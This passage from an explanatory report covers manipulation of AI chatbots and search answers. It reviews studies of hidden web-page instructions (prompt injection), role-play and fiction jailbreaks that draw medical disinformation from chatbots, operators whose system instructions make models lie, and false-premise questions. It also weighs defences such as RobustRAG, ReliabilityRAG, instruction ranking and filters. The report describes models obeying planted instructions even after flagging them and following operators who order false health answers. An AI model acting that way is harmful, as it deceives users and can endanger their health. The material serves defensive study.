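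The count is a minimum. The search looked for known phrases, so it would miss subtler wording and many instructions in other languages. It would also miss cloaked pages, which show their instructions only to particular chatbots.

Google reported that malicious instructions in the same archive rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which published its own findings the same week, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that people are sharing tools.

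### How often models obey

No published study seems to give a success rate for hidden instructions in today's consumer chatbots. The best evidence comes from tests of the underlying models without the filters and other protections that companies may add to their products.

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 attempts in all. The models followed the instruction in 81 attempts (1.6%). Small models did so 4.2% of the time, and the two commercial models of undisclosed size did so in five of 800 attempts (0.6%).

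Across all 13 models, the rate varied with the page's format, from 3.9% for plain text to 1.1% for the page's full code and 0.2% for the complete response from the server. Code can reveal that a passage is invisible or sits in a comment, and extracting the plain text removes those clues. But the rates for the longer formats are low partly because some models couldn't fit the longest pages into their context and gave no usable answer in about a quarter of the attempts with complete responses. Some instructions may also have been lost in the conversion to plain text, in which case the rate for those the models actually read was higher than 3.9%.

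The commercial models pointed out the instruction in about a quarter of their attempts. In six cases across the study, a model recognised the instruction as malicious but still carried it out, for instance by switching to German. A user who sees a warning might therefore wrongly assume that the rest of the answer is sound.

These rates are for whatever instructions people put on their websites, many of them crude. An attacker who tested different wordings against a particular chatbot might succeed much more often. The task also matters, because an instruction to write nonsense clearly conflicts with a request for a summary, whereas praise for a camera fits into an answer about cameras.

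*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) compared persuasion with commands in newer models, much as the Guardian had done with its camera page. Paeng gave each model 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four documents covered a little-known Edifier product, and he altered one of those four. In one condition he added persuasive material, such as emotional stories and an unsupported claim to be number one. In another he added only a hidden instruction.

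| Model | Original documents | Persuasive text | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% |

The percentages show how often each model put the Edifier earbuds among its top two. The instruction raised the rate for GPT-4o-mini, and the rate also rose for three GPT-5 models. The instruction lowered it for Claude Sonnet and Opus. Persuasion clearly raised the rate for Haiku and Sonnet, but the smaller rises for the other two models could be due to chance.

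Paeng argues that Claude's safety training made it penalize the whole brand. His results are good evidence of a brand-wide penalty only for Opus, which recommended the Edifier earbuds 8% of the time when the altered document contained the hidden instruction and 28% when he replaced that document with one about another brand's product. Sonnet's rate was 8% in both cases, so it may have ignored the altered document. The experiment also can't show that safety training is the cause, because OpenAI trains its models for safety too and the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

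Paeng raises the possibility that, if Opus does penalize brands like this, someone could damage a competitor by hiding instructions in a page that praises it. A shopper would have no reason to suspect anything, because the Claude models never refused to answer and other brands took the place of the Edifier earbuds in the ranking.

A model may rarely obey hidden instructions because it is too weak to carry them out, rather than because it resists them. *SearchInject* (2026) got all 104 of its planted pages into the top five results, yet its 416 answers from two small models contained no confirmed case of obedience (16 were unclear). Some of the pages asked for tasks such as turning text into a simple cipher, and several answers attempted the task but got it wrong. The two models also answered only 38% to 52% of ordinary questions correctly.

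Saxton's system, which uses Claude, a capable model, read four instructions on his bin page in each of three test runs. It listed them as untrusted and followed none. One told it to say that garden-waste collection was free, but it reported the page's price of £52 every time. This is encouraging but weak evidence about how often such instructions work. Even if the 12 attempts were independent, a model that followed one instruction in five would still have about a 7% chance of following none of them.

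In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) got a different result with an algebra quiz. He gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, a PDF with five visible problems and a sixth that only software could read, and asked for worked answers. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. An extra quiz problem looks like part of the work the user asked for, unlike an order to lie about a price, which contradicts the rest of the page.

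## Chatbots instructed to give false answers

Developers train models to distrust instructions found in web pages but to follow those of the operator who sets up the chatbot. An operator who wants false answers can therefore request them in the system instructions, which customers normally don't see, without hiding anything in a web page.

Users can also lead a chatbot to state falsehoods. Some ask for false text outright, or use role-play or a story to get past a refusal. Others ask questions based on a false assumption, often without realising it.

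### Health chatbots built to misinform

In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an operator could turn a general-purpose model into a source of health disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose. They used five models through their developer interfaces: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google), Grok Beta (xAI) and Llama 3.2-90B Vision (Meta). They gave each model system instructions to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal and scientific tone.

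The researchers asked each model ten questions twice and got disinformation in 88 of the 100 answers. Four models gave a false answer every time, while Claude did so 8 times out of 20. The false answers claimed, for example, that HIV spreads through the air, that garlic can replace antibiotics and that 5G causes infertility. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) reports that the false answers included fake citations to real medical journals.

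The 88% is an average of four models at 100% and Claude at 40%, so it describes none of them well. Claude's 40% is a rough figure, because its eight false answers could have come from as few as four questions. But the gap between Claude and the others is too large to be due to chance, and it shows that a model can sometimes refuse its operator.

Operators often have good reasons to change how a model answers. A shop may want its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, and a language school may want one that plays a waiter. The model has to distinguish such instructions from harmful ones. An instruction to tell patients that HIV is airborne should be easy to recognize as harmful, but four of the five models followed it.

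Adding web search wouldn't necessarily protect the customers. The operator decides whether the chatbot searches, and if it does, the operator's instructions are still in the context alongside any accurate pages it finds.

People who can't code can also build customised chatbots and share them through OpenAI's GPT Store. Modi and colleagues built one there that gave false health answers. They kept it hidden, and it no longer exists, according to The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* They also searched the store for public chatbots that seemed to do the same and found two, The Daily Star says. RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports a 97% disinformation rate for the public chatbots.

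The researchers were looking for chatbots that gave false answers, so a high rate among those they found is unsurprising, and the 97% doesn't measure how many of the store's health chatbots misinform people. The finding does show that customised chatbots of this kind were already available to the public. Some of their creators may not have meant to deceive anyone, since a person who believes that a diet cures cancer could build a very similar chatbot.

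### Who is deceived

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot into giving a false answer knows that the answer is false, but people who see a screenshot of it may not. However, anyone can fake such a screenshot by editing the text on the screen, so jailbreaking adds little to what a liar could already do.

A chatbot customised to give false answers is especially useful to the person who set it up because it can respond to doubts. If a patient says she doubts that garlic will cure her infection, the chatbot can produce a new argument and another invented reference. She has asked an honest question, so nothing she typed would make her suspicious of the reply.

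The success rates for operators and users therefore measure different harms. If an operator's instructions work every time, every customer who asks an affected question gets a false answer. A role-play prompt that always works lets anyone generate false text, but they still have to find readers for it. Cyprus Mail quotes Ashley Hopkins, the 2025 study's senior author, as saying that malicious actors will "inevitably attempt to exploit" a technology that is open to misuse. That may well be right, though propagandists were already writing false articles before they had chatbots.

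### Role-play and fiction

Many of the same researchers later tested whether users could get disinformation from ordinary consumer chatbots. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) gave each of six chatbots 90 prompts between 27 and 30 November 2025. The prompts covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. A third of the prompts asked for disinformation directly, a third gave the chatbot a character to play, and a third used a fictional setting. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

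| Chatbot | Direct request (of 30) | Role-play (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini refused every direct request but complied with every role-play prompt. A tester who used only direct requests would have ranked it equal to ChatGPT and Claude. Grok, unusually, resisted role-play prompts more than direct requests.

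The product around the model seems to matter as well as the model. When the researchers ran the direct prompts in 2023, ChatGPT and Copilot both used GPT-4, yet ChatGPT produced some disinformation and Copilot refused every time. By November 2025 the results had reversed. The two chatbots no longer used the same model, so the later difference could come from the model, Microsoft's safeguards or both.

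Fictional requests are also the hardest to judge. A novelist may have a good reason to want a speech for a quack doctor, and a chatbot that writes one hasn't deceived her. The speech becomes disinformation if somebody posts it as advice. The study included no harmless creative requests, so the zeros for ChatGPT and Claude don't show whether they would have refused the novelist too.

Each prompt in this test started a new conversation, whereas a real user can keep trying. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes an experiment in which researchers asked for medical disinformation over four consecutive rounds. An OpenAI reasoning model, which they used through Copilot, refused in 15 of 50 cases and complied in the rest. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with nearly every request.

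### Questions that assume a falsehood

A user can unintentionally prompt a chatbot to give a false answer. If a user asks why a minister resigned when she has not, the chatbot may explain her resignation and leave the user more confident that it happened.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on models with web search switched on. They wrote multiple-choice questions from BBC News stories published the same day. For four days, they also altered questions about US and Canadian news to include one false detail each. For example, the BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had carried out 53% of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation.

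Four models each answered 100 altered questions. On the original questions they had scored between 88% and 96%.

| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The scores in the last column probably understate how well the models would do in conversation. In the Project 2025 question, the only way to reject the premise was to choose "Insufficient information to answer". A model that detected the wrong attribution but still chose 53% would be marked wrong, although in a chat it could give the figure and name the right source. Claude detected the false detail in at least 32 cases where its answer was marked wrong.

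The other column, which comes closer to measuring deception, shows that the models accepted the false detail in 20% to 64% of cases. Users might see different rates, because the researchers gave credit when a model flagged the problem in its reasoning, which a chatbot may not show. The researchers also wrote the altered questions to be subtle, and they call the results suggestive rather than an estimate of everyday performance.

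How forcefully the user states the falsehood also matters. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions at five strengths. The mildest was a neutral question, and the strongest was a demand for an article with evidence for the claim, much like NewsGuard's malign prompts. The models had extra reasoning turned on but apparently no web search. Depending on the model, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level.

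Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. It also made the models less likely to stay neutral, so their wrong answers sounded more certain. The researchers read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 43% of these responses, the model selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always after a request to write something supporting the claim.

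### Whether web search helps

A search could turn up a page that corrects the user's mistake. It could also return pages that contain the same mistake, because the system builds its search queries from the user's question. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) gives the example of a Google search for the "beneficial effects of nicotine". The AI answer listed better mood, better concentration and reduced appetite. Some of these effects are real, but a query only for benefits is likely to return pages about benefits.

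Suzgun and colleagues believe that the models in their test accepted the user's version of events and then looked for material that fit it. Their results are consistent with that, but they didn't ask the altered questions with search switched off. They made that comparison only for ordinary questions, where accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points without search. Search clearly helps models answer sound questions about today's news, but this comparison doesn't show how it affects their answers to faulty ones.

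Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared answers with and without web search more directly. They extracted the assumptions from a set of questions and asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each was true. For simple facts from the public database Wikidata, the model rejected 92.3% of the false assumptions without web search and 93.7% with it. For false assumptions about cancer, the figures were 93% and 96%.

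Search made so little difference because the model already rejected nearly all the false assumptions once it was told to check them. Users don't give that instruction in ordinary conversation, and Wang and colleagues found that models simply asked to answer a question rarely rejected its false assumption.

Telling a chatbot to check every assumption can also lead it to reject true ones. Even with web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 24% of the true Wikidata assumptions and 69% of the true ones about cancer. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real user questions and judged that about 13 contained a false assumption. Suppose that 1,000 questions contain one assumption each and 130 of these are false. At the Wikidata rates, the chatbot would reject 122 of the false assumptions but also 206 true ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong.

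Wang and colleagues weight their results by that 13% and conclude that answering directly works best overall. But their score treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and failing to correct a patient who believes that a diet cures cancer could do far more harm than needlessly questioning a true statement. They also point out that false assumptions may be more common in questions about medicine or law, which people know less about.

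A search is also less likely to correct the user when nobody has published a correction. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a test with a made-up idea called "Jevin's theory of social echoes". Perplexity and the Arc search engine explained it confidently, with graphs and bogus references. Nobody had published a page explaining that the theory didn't exist, just as nobody had for bixonimania before the press reported the hoax. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that assistants were better at supporting their claims with credible sources on health and politics than on local subjects, where such sources are harder to find. Search is therefore more likely to correct a well-known vaccine myth than a false belief about a local builder.

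A better test would use the same loaded questions with search on and off, some based on falsehoods that websites have thoroughly corrected and others on falsehoods they haven't. If search helps only with the corrected falsehoods, users would need an explicit warning when a chatbot finds nothing reliable about a claim.

### Models released in 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2025 system-instruction study on models released in 2026. The closest follow-up is the consumer test of November 2025, and Suzgun and colleagues' February 2026 test of false premises also used models from 2025. The 88% figure describes models that their developers have since replaced, so it can't be taken as a current rate. There is also little independent evidence that the replacements would refuse a malicious operator.

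*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own published results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview handled false premises honestly in 80.0% of cases, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. On MASK, a test of whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false, Mythos Preview stayed honest 95.4% of the time. By these figures, the model has more trouble with false premises than with pressure to lie, which is a different problem.

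Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, than through the developer interface without system instructions. Anthropic credits the safety instructions it supplies on the site. Modi and colleagues also used system instructions in 2025, but to give chatbots malicious directions. Developers who build their own chatbots on Opus 5 write the system instructions themselves, so their customers get Anthropic's extra protection only if the developers include similar safety instructions.

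## Defences and where they fail

Safety instructions, such as those Anthropic adds on claude.ai, take effect when the model is about to write. A company can also step in earlier, by keeping a false page out of the search results or comparing several pages before the model relies on any of them, or later, by withholding an answer or attaching a warning. Nearly all of these defences are weakest against a plainly written false page on a subject that nobody else has covered.

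### Google's spam rules

Until 15 May 2026, Google defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly". The definition now refers to featuring content prominently, and gives "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as one example. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* prints both versions. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification that the rules cover all of Google Search. As before, a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

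Several of the practices the policy names match manipulations that people have used on chatbots. It bans white text on a white background, cloaking, and the mass production of pages that add nothing for users. The last of these fairly describes what the Liqing software does. Under keyword stuffing, the policy mentions lists of phone numbers "without substantial added value".

Germain's hot-dog page fits none of these, because he wrote a single page himself, in plain view, on his own website. Only the general definition covers it, and that definition depends on the author's intent, which a program can't observe by reading the page.

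Pages on respectable sites are another weak point. Google has to judge new pages before it knows much about them, so it sensibly presumes that a new page is generally about as good as the rest of its domain. But the criminals behind the fake support numbers put some of those numbers on government and university sites. A separate Google rule covers outside content published on a well-ranked site mainly to borrow its ranking, but it generally doesn't apply to forums and comment sections. In the European Economic Area, Google may rank the offending pages separately from their host but doesn't apply its manual penalty.

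The rules also protect only Google's own products. A page that Google removes can still reach ChatGPT through another search provider. Tenable's cloaked site showed its false version only to ChatGPT's crawler, so Google would have seen nothing wrong.

### Whether manipulation has continued

The first spam update after the new wording ran from 24 to 26 June. Google called it "a normal spam update" for all languages and locations, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that the update enforced the policy on AI answers along with older spam policies, but that Google hadn't explained how it would detect this kind of manipulation. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) records another update from 18 to 21 August. Search Engine Journal's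 *Prediction* counts four spam updates in 2026 by early October, compared with one in all of 2025. Google is updating its spam systems more often, but the number of updates doesn't show how many false answers they prevented.

Google's earlier rules took time to have an effect. PPC Land (2026) notes that Google announced its rule on borrowed site reputation in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand in May, and was still developing automated detection in 2025. Action against paid links took far longer. Google released its Penguin update against them in 2012 but did not fully deploy its current automated detection system until December 2022.

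The best sign of progress is in how Google treats "best of" lists that companies publish with themselves in first place. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes Ray's test of 100 searches for business software. AI Overviews cited such lists 38% less than before, and 83% of the Google AI answers that did cite one didn't recommend the company that wrote it. Ray had already argued in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026) that Google now seems to decide separately which pages to cite and which companies to recommend.

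Enforcement should cause a drop in citations, but Ahrefs found that chatbots' citations also change a lot without it. The 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI would have recommended these companies anyway, and a company that has to call itself the best may get few recommendations from others. Ray also has a commercial interest in the subject because she advises companies that Google has penalised.

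*Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026), however, reports that traffic to sellers' own lists rose by a median of 38% after Google supposedly demoted them. (This figure is unrelated to the earlier 38%.) Both findings can be true, because a list can lose its place in the AI answer and still gain visitors from the ordinary links below. But a company whose traffic is rising has little reason to stop publishing lists.

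Firms also still openly sell paid mentions and places in other people's lists, usually without disclosure, according to Ray's *Prediction*. Google's policy clearly forbids buying links that pass on ranking credit. But a language model can pick up a company's name from text without a link, so a seller can drop the link and avoid the clearest rule. Google's guidance on mentions without links is milder. PPC Land quotes Google as saying that seeking inauthentic ones "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Chinese regulators have fined such providers, but the fines don't seem to have ended the trade in China either.

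### Fake authors

In October 2026, Google updated its guidance for site owners to describe invented author profiles, with AI-generated portraits or false credentials, as deceptive and a sign of a low-quality page. Such profiles make planted pages more persuasive. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance* points out that the new paragraph doesn't say how Google's systems would recognise a fake profile.

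The technology site Futurism exposed the best-known recent case on 17 September, when it reported that Brown Brothers Media had bought struggling news sites and filled them with thousands of articles under invented names. Mancini, in *Google Warns Publishers That Fake Writers*, says that the sites then showed signs of heavy suppression in Google's results and that the company stopped publishing. Until then, much of its traffic had come from Google. So Google can act quickly once someone has identified the fakes, but this case gives little reason to think it would have found them on its own.

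An automated check could look for other evidence that an author exists, such as a university page or earlier publications. That might have caught Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, the bixonimania papers' imaginary lead author, whose university didn't exist either. But it would also count against real people who lack this evidence, such as a nurse writing her first article.

Google told publishers that it is "critical" to check AI-generated content by hand before publishing it. Checking could reduce honest mistakes that chatbots might otherwise repeat, but it would not stop someone from planting a false page on purpose.

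Reports from the public may help more with deliberate fakes. Since April, Google has said that it may use them as grounds for manual penalties. An airline can therefore report a page that lists a scammer's phone number, but the report will help less if many customers have already found the page.

### Giving credible sources more weight

If a false page stays in the search results, the system can still give it less weight. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a method called RAGRank that adds a source's authority to its retrieval score.

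Suppose a system ranks pages by multiplying relevance by authority, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A planted page with a relevance of 0.9 and an authority of 0.2 scores 0.18. An established site with a relevance of 0.7 and an authority of 0.8 scores 0.56 and ranks higher. In a data void, the established site has nothing on the subject, so its relevance might be only 0.1. Its score would then be 0.08, and the planted page would rank above it despite having low authority.

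A designer could exclude pages with an authority below 0.3, which would have kept out Thomas Germain's little-visited website. But his website is also the natural place to look for facts about him. Authority describes a site's record across many subjects, so a cutoff can exclude small sites that are often the best sources on narrow subjects.

In Luo and Chen's experiment, moving established publishers to the top of the results reduced fake recommendations only modestly. Google also lets people choose sites they want to see more of, and since late May it has been extending this feature, "preferred sources", to AI Overviews and AI Mode. This might help a reader who has chosen good newspapers, but it could equally favour an unreliable site that the reader likes.

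### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads ten pages at once, one of them can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system designed to prevent this. It divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer the question from each group alone, so a false passage can spoil only the answer from its own group. It then combines the answers.

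Combining the answers is difficult because they can say the same thing in different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". In one version of RobustRAG, the system extracts keywords from each answer and keeps the common ones. It counts a keyword at most once per answer, so a planted passage that repeats a product's name 50 times adds only one to that name's count. The model then writes its final answer from the common keywords without seeing the passages again. A second version combines the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. These always lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far any one group of passages can shift the total.

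RobustRAG reduced attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues also proved that no attacker within the limits they set could change the outcome. On a set of questions about current news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. RobustRAG was provably safe on 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system had no such guarantee. But the models tested were small or are now old (the best known was GPT-3.5), and most tests allowed only one false passage in ten.

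The number of false passages matters less than the number of accurate passages that contradict them. The table shows four possible searches, each returning ten passages. The system answers from each passage separately and takes the most common answer, ignoring passages that don't address the question.

| What the ten passages contain | Votes for a true or honest answer | Votes for the false answer | Result |
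|---|---|---|---|
| Seven true, three false | 7 | 3 | The true answer wins |
| Two true, three false, five irrelevant | 2 | 3 | The false answer wins |
| Two false, eight irrelevant (a data void) | 0 | 2 | The false answer wins |
| Seven honest reviews that each prefer a different product, three false reviews that agree | 1 for each product | 3 | The false answer leads |

In the first row, the three false pages are clearly outvoted. If the model had read all ten pages together, it might have been swayed by three that agreed, as many models were in Chen and colleagues' experiment. In the third row, the data void, two false pages are enough to win because there are no votes against them. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, noting that even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone when malicious ones outnumber useful honest ones.

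The last row matters for shopping and travel, where honest reviewers often disagree and a coordinated minority can win the vote. Voting works much better for questions with one right answer, but it still counts pages rather than authors, so one author can add votes by publishing more pages.

The size of the groups affects the result. If the system puts the ten passages into five pairs to save time, and an attacker's three passages land in different pairs, they may spoil three of the five answers. The true answer can then lose a vote it would have won 7–3 if the system had used each passage separately.

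Requiring a minimum number of votes would help in the data void. A system that answered only when at least four passages agreed would decline to name a hot-dog champion, but it would also decline whenever a subject had only two pages, both accurate.

### Using search rank to break ties

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that RobustRAG loses too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or token probabilities, and struggles with long answers. Like RobustRAG, its system starts by answering from each page separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions (45 comparisons for ten pages). The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. The main model then reads those pages in full.

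If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this defence would remove every false page as long as fewer than half of the pages were false. For a checker that sometimes errs, the researchers' proof holds only if at most one page in five is false and the errors are rare. The checker they used was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70.2% of the time on a deliberately difficult one.

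The two teams disagree about whether to trust search rank. Xiang and colleagues ignore it because attackers can manipulate it, while Shen and colleagues rely on it because search companies have spent more than 20 years making manipulation difficult. For a question such as which car sells best in the US, Shen and colleagues are probably right, since a false page would have to outrank many well-known sites. For a question that nobody has written about, a new false page can rank first. If the only other relevant page is accurate but ranks second, the two pages contradict each other, and ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie by keeping the higher-ranked false page.

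Newer defences mostly make a similar assumption, that honest texts outnumber false ones. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for passages that stand out from the rest in a helper model's internal calculations. Its guarantee holds only if most of the retrieved passages are honest. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several sets of three from the eight texts the search returned and combines the model's results from each set. Its tests included only one false text by default, so 35 of the 56 possible sets contained no false text. With two false texts, only 20 sets would be free of them, although a set that contains one won't always lead to a false answer.

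*GuardRAG* (2026) treats agreement between passages as a possible warning sign. It groups similar passages and removes groups that look coordinated. This might catch the eleven Apollo-9 articles, but it works poorly when the search returns only a few false passages, because they don't form a clear pattern. It can also remove honest passages that closely agree. If a dozen newspapers print the same agency report, a voting system may count twelve votes for its claims, while GuardRAG may remove the articles as coordinated. Neither method can tell from the text alone whether agreement is honest, because that depends on who wrote the pages and why.

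### Teaching a model whom to obey

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. In a typical training example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to write an advert instead. The developer rewards the summary and penalises the advert. After many such examples, the model learns to follow its developer's rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and to treat orders in a web page as text to report or ignore.

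This seems to work well against crude attacks, which seldom succeeded in the tests described earlier. But the ranking is a learned behaviour, which the model can fail to apply, so David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

Restricting what a chatbot can do works better against theft than against falsehoods. A developer can stop the chatbot from sending emails or opening private files, so that an attacker who hijacks it gets nothing valuable. Neither restriction prevents false answers, because the chatbot must still be able to answer questions.

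Filters are meant to remove the instructions before the model reads them. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* mentions a method that strips hidden prompts from a page's code, and Google said in April 2026 that it was already detecting indirect prompt injection, according to ForkLog. A filter can compare the text in the code with the text a visitor would see and discard whatever is hidden. However, Google's spam policy lists several legitimate uses of hidden text, including expandable sections and descriptions for screen readers. A filter that discarded all hidden text might remove the answer to a question on a company's help page.

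A filter that looks for suspicious wording must very rarely flag harmless pages, because so few pages contain malicious instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight such pages per million. A filter that caught all eight but wrongly flagged one harmless page in 1,000 would flag about 1,000 harmless pages per million, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. The real number of malicious pages is probably higher, but it would have to be over 100 times higher before most of the flags were correct. Attackers can also study a defence and adapt to it, so good results against older attacks may overstate how well it will work.

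Neither the training nor the filters help with a false page that contains no instructions, such as the Apollo-9 articles, which only made claims about the product. If developers trained a model to disbelieve web pages as well as ignore their instructions, searching the web would be pointless.

### Declining, warning and citing

A chatbot can also decline to answer when its sources are poor. Google already shows AI Overviews much less often on some subjects. WashU (2026), whose researchers ran the audit of 55,393 searches described earlier, reports that Overviews appeared for 46.1% of searches about hobbies and leisure, but 7.5% of those about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government. The researchers see this as a sign of editorial choices that Google hasn't disclosed. The wording of searches may explain part of the gap, because questions produce Overviews far more often than other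 searches, and people may search for politicians mostly by name.

Google loses relatively little by declining to answer, since the user still gets a page of links. When a chatbot declines, the user may get nothing, which could be one reason the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits had stopped declining by August 2025.

One defence is to warn users without changing the answer. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports Ray's advice that users should assume they are "being manipulated" until better systems exist. This is prudent, but because it applies to every answer, it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Specific warnings are more useful. In one experiment, for example, Claude said that a tour company "markets itself as" top-rated. A chatbot could routinely say when a claim comes only from the seller's website, or when it found no independent source.

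Citations let users check for themselves, but a cited page often doesn't support everything in the answer. The WashU researchers divided about 7,600 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages that Google cited. About 11% of the claims were unsupported by those pages or contradicted them. An Overview had about 13 claims on average, of which one or two would fail the check. Like other tests of faithfulness, this one can't detect falsehoods planted in the cited pages.

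Citations only protect people who open them, and the evidence suggests that few do. As described earlier, people click less on searches with an AI Overview. Mancini also reports that visits from Google Search to news sites and other publishers in the analytics company Chartbeat's network fell by 40.2% between July 2025 and July 2026. Some of that fall may come from ranking changes or from people searching elsewhere. Seer Interactive, which tracked 5.47 million search queries for its clients and other brands, thinks the decline in clicks on ordinary results may have begun to level off in early 2026, though it doesn't expect a return to the old rates.

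None of these figures measures how often people open a source to check a claim. If one user in 20 did so and half of those recognised a planted page, the citation would protect 2.5% of users, and perhaps none if the site used cloaking.

### What stricter defences cost

Every rule that removes false answers also removes some true ones, as Luo and Chen's filters did. The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried on research agents also had drawbacks. Whether such drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

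If *p* is the chance that an answer is false, *B* the benefit of a true answer and *H* the harm of a false one, answering is better than declining when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

A chatbot should answer a question about a hot-dog contest whenever it is more likely right than wrong, because a false answer does about as much harm as a true one does good. For a bank's login page, a false answer might do 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, in which case the chatbot should answer only if the chance of error is below 1%. In Netcraft's test of login pages, 1.7% of the answers contained a malicious link. A company can't know the exact chance of error for any one answer, but it could at least set stricter rules for bank details, medicines and support numbers than for trivia. For some of these, it could keep a list of official addresses instead of relying on the open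 web.

Much of the harm from cautious rules about sources falls on small and new sites. A local builder's own website may be the only source for his current prices. A rule that requires several sources excludes it, and a rule that favours established publishers puts it below a national directory with old information. The same rules favour famous brands over new ones that may be just as good. AI Overviews already rely less on users' posts than Google's ordinary first-page results do, according to WashU. This probably makes them harder to manipulate, but they may also miss a customer's account of what went wrong.

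True and false news reports can look alike for the first few hours, when few independent sources have confirmed either. If a chatbot waits for three newsrooms to confirm a report, it will avoid some fabricated stories, such as the one about Chinese cargo planes flying to Iran. But it may also leave out a real evacuation order that only the county has published. Waiting also doesn't help if a network such as Pravda copies a false story to many sites before reporters have looked into it.

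Checking pages separately also takes time. With ten passages in ten groups, the keyword version of RobustRAG has to produce ten answers before the final one. It can produce them at the same time, but the company still pays for all ten. That expense may be reasonable for a medical question but wasteful for one about film times.

Site owners can't easily tell when a defence has wrongly excluded their site. Google notifies the owner when it imposes a manual penalty for borrowed site reputation, and the owner can ask for a review. But as Search Engine Journal notes, no dashboard shows owners whether an AI answer used their site. A builder whose accurate page fails a chatbot's credibility check may never find out, and has nobody to appeal to.
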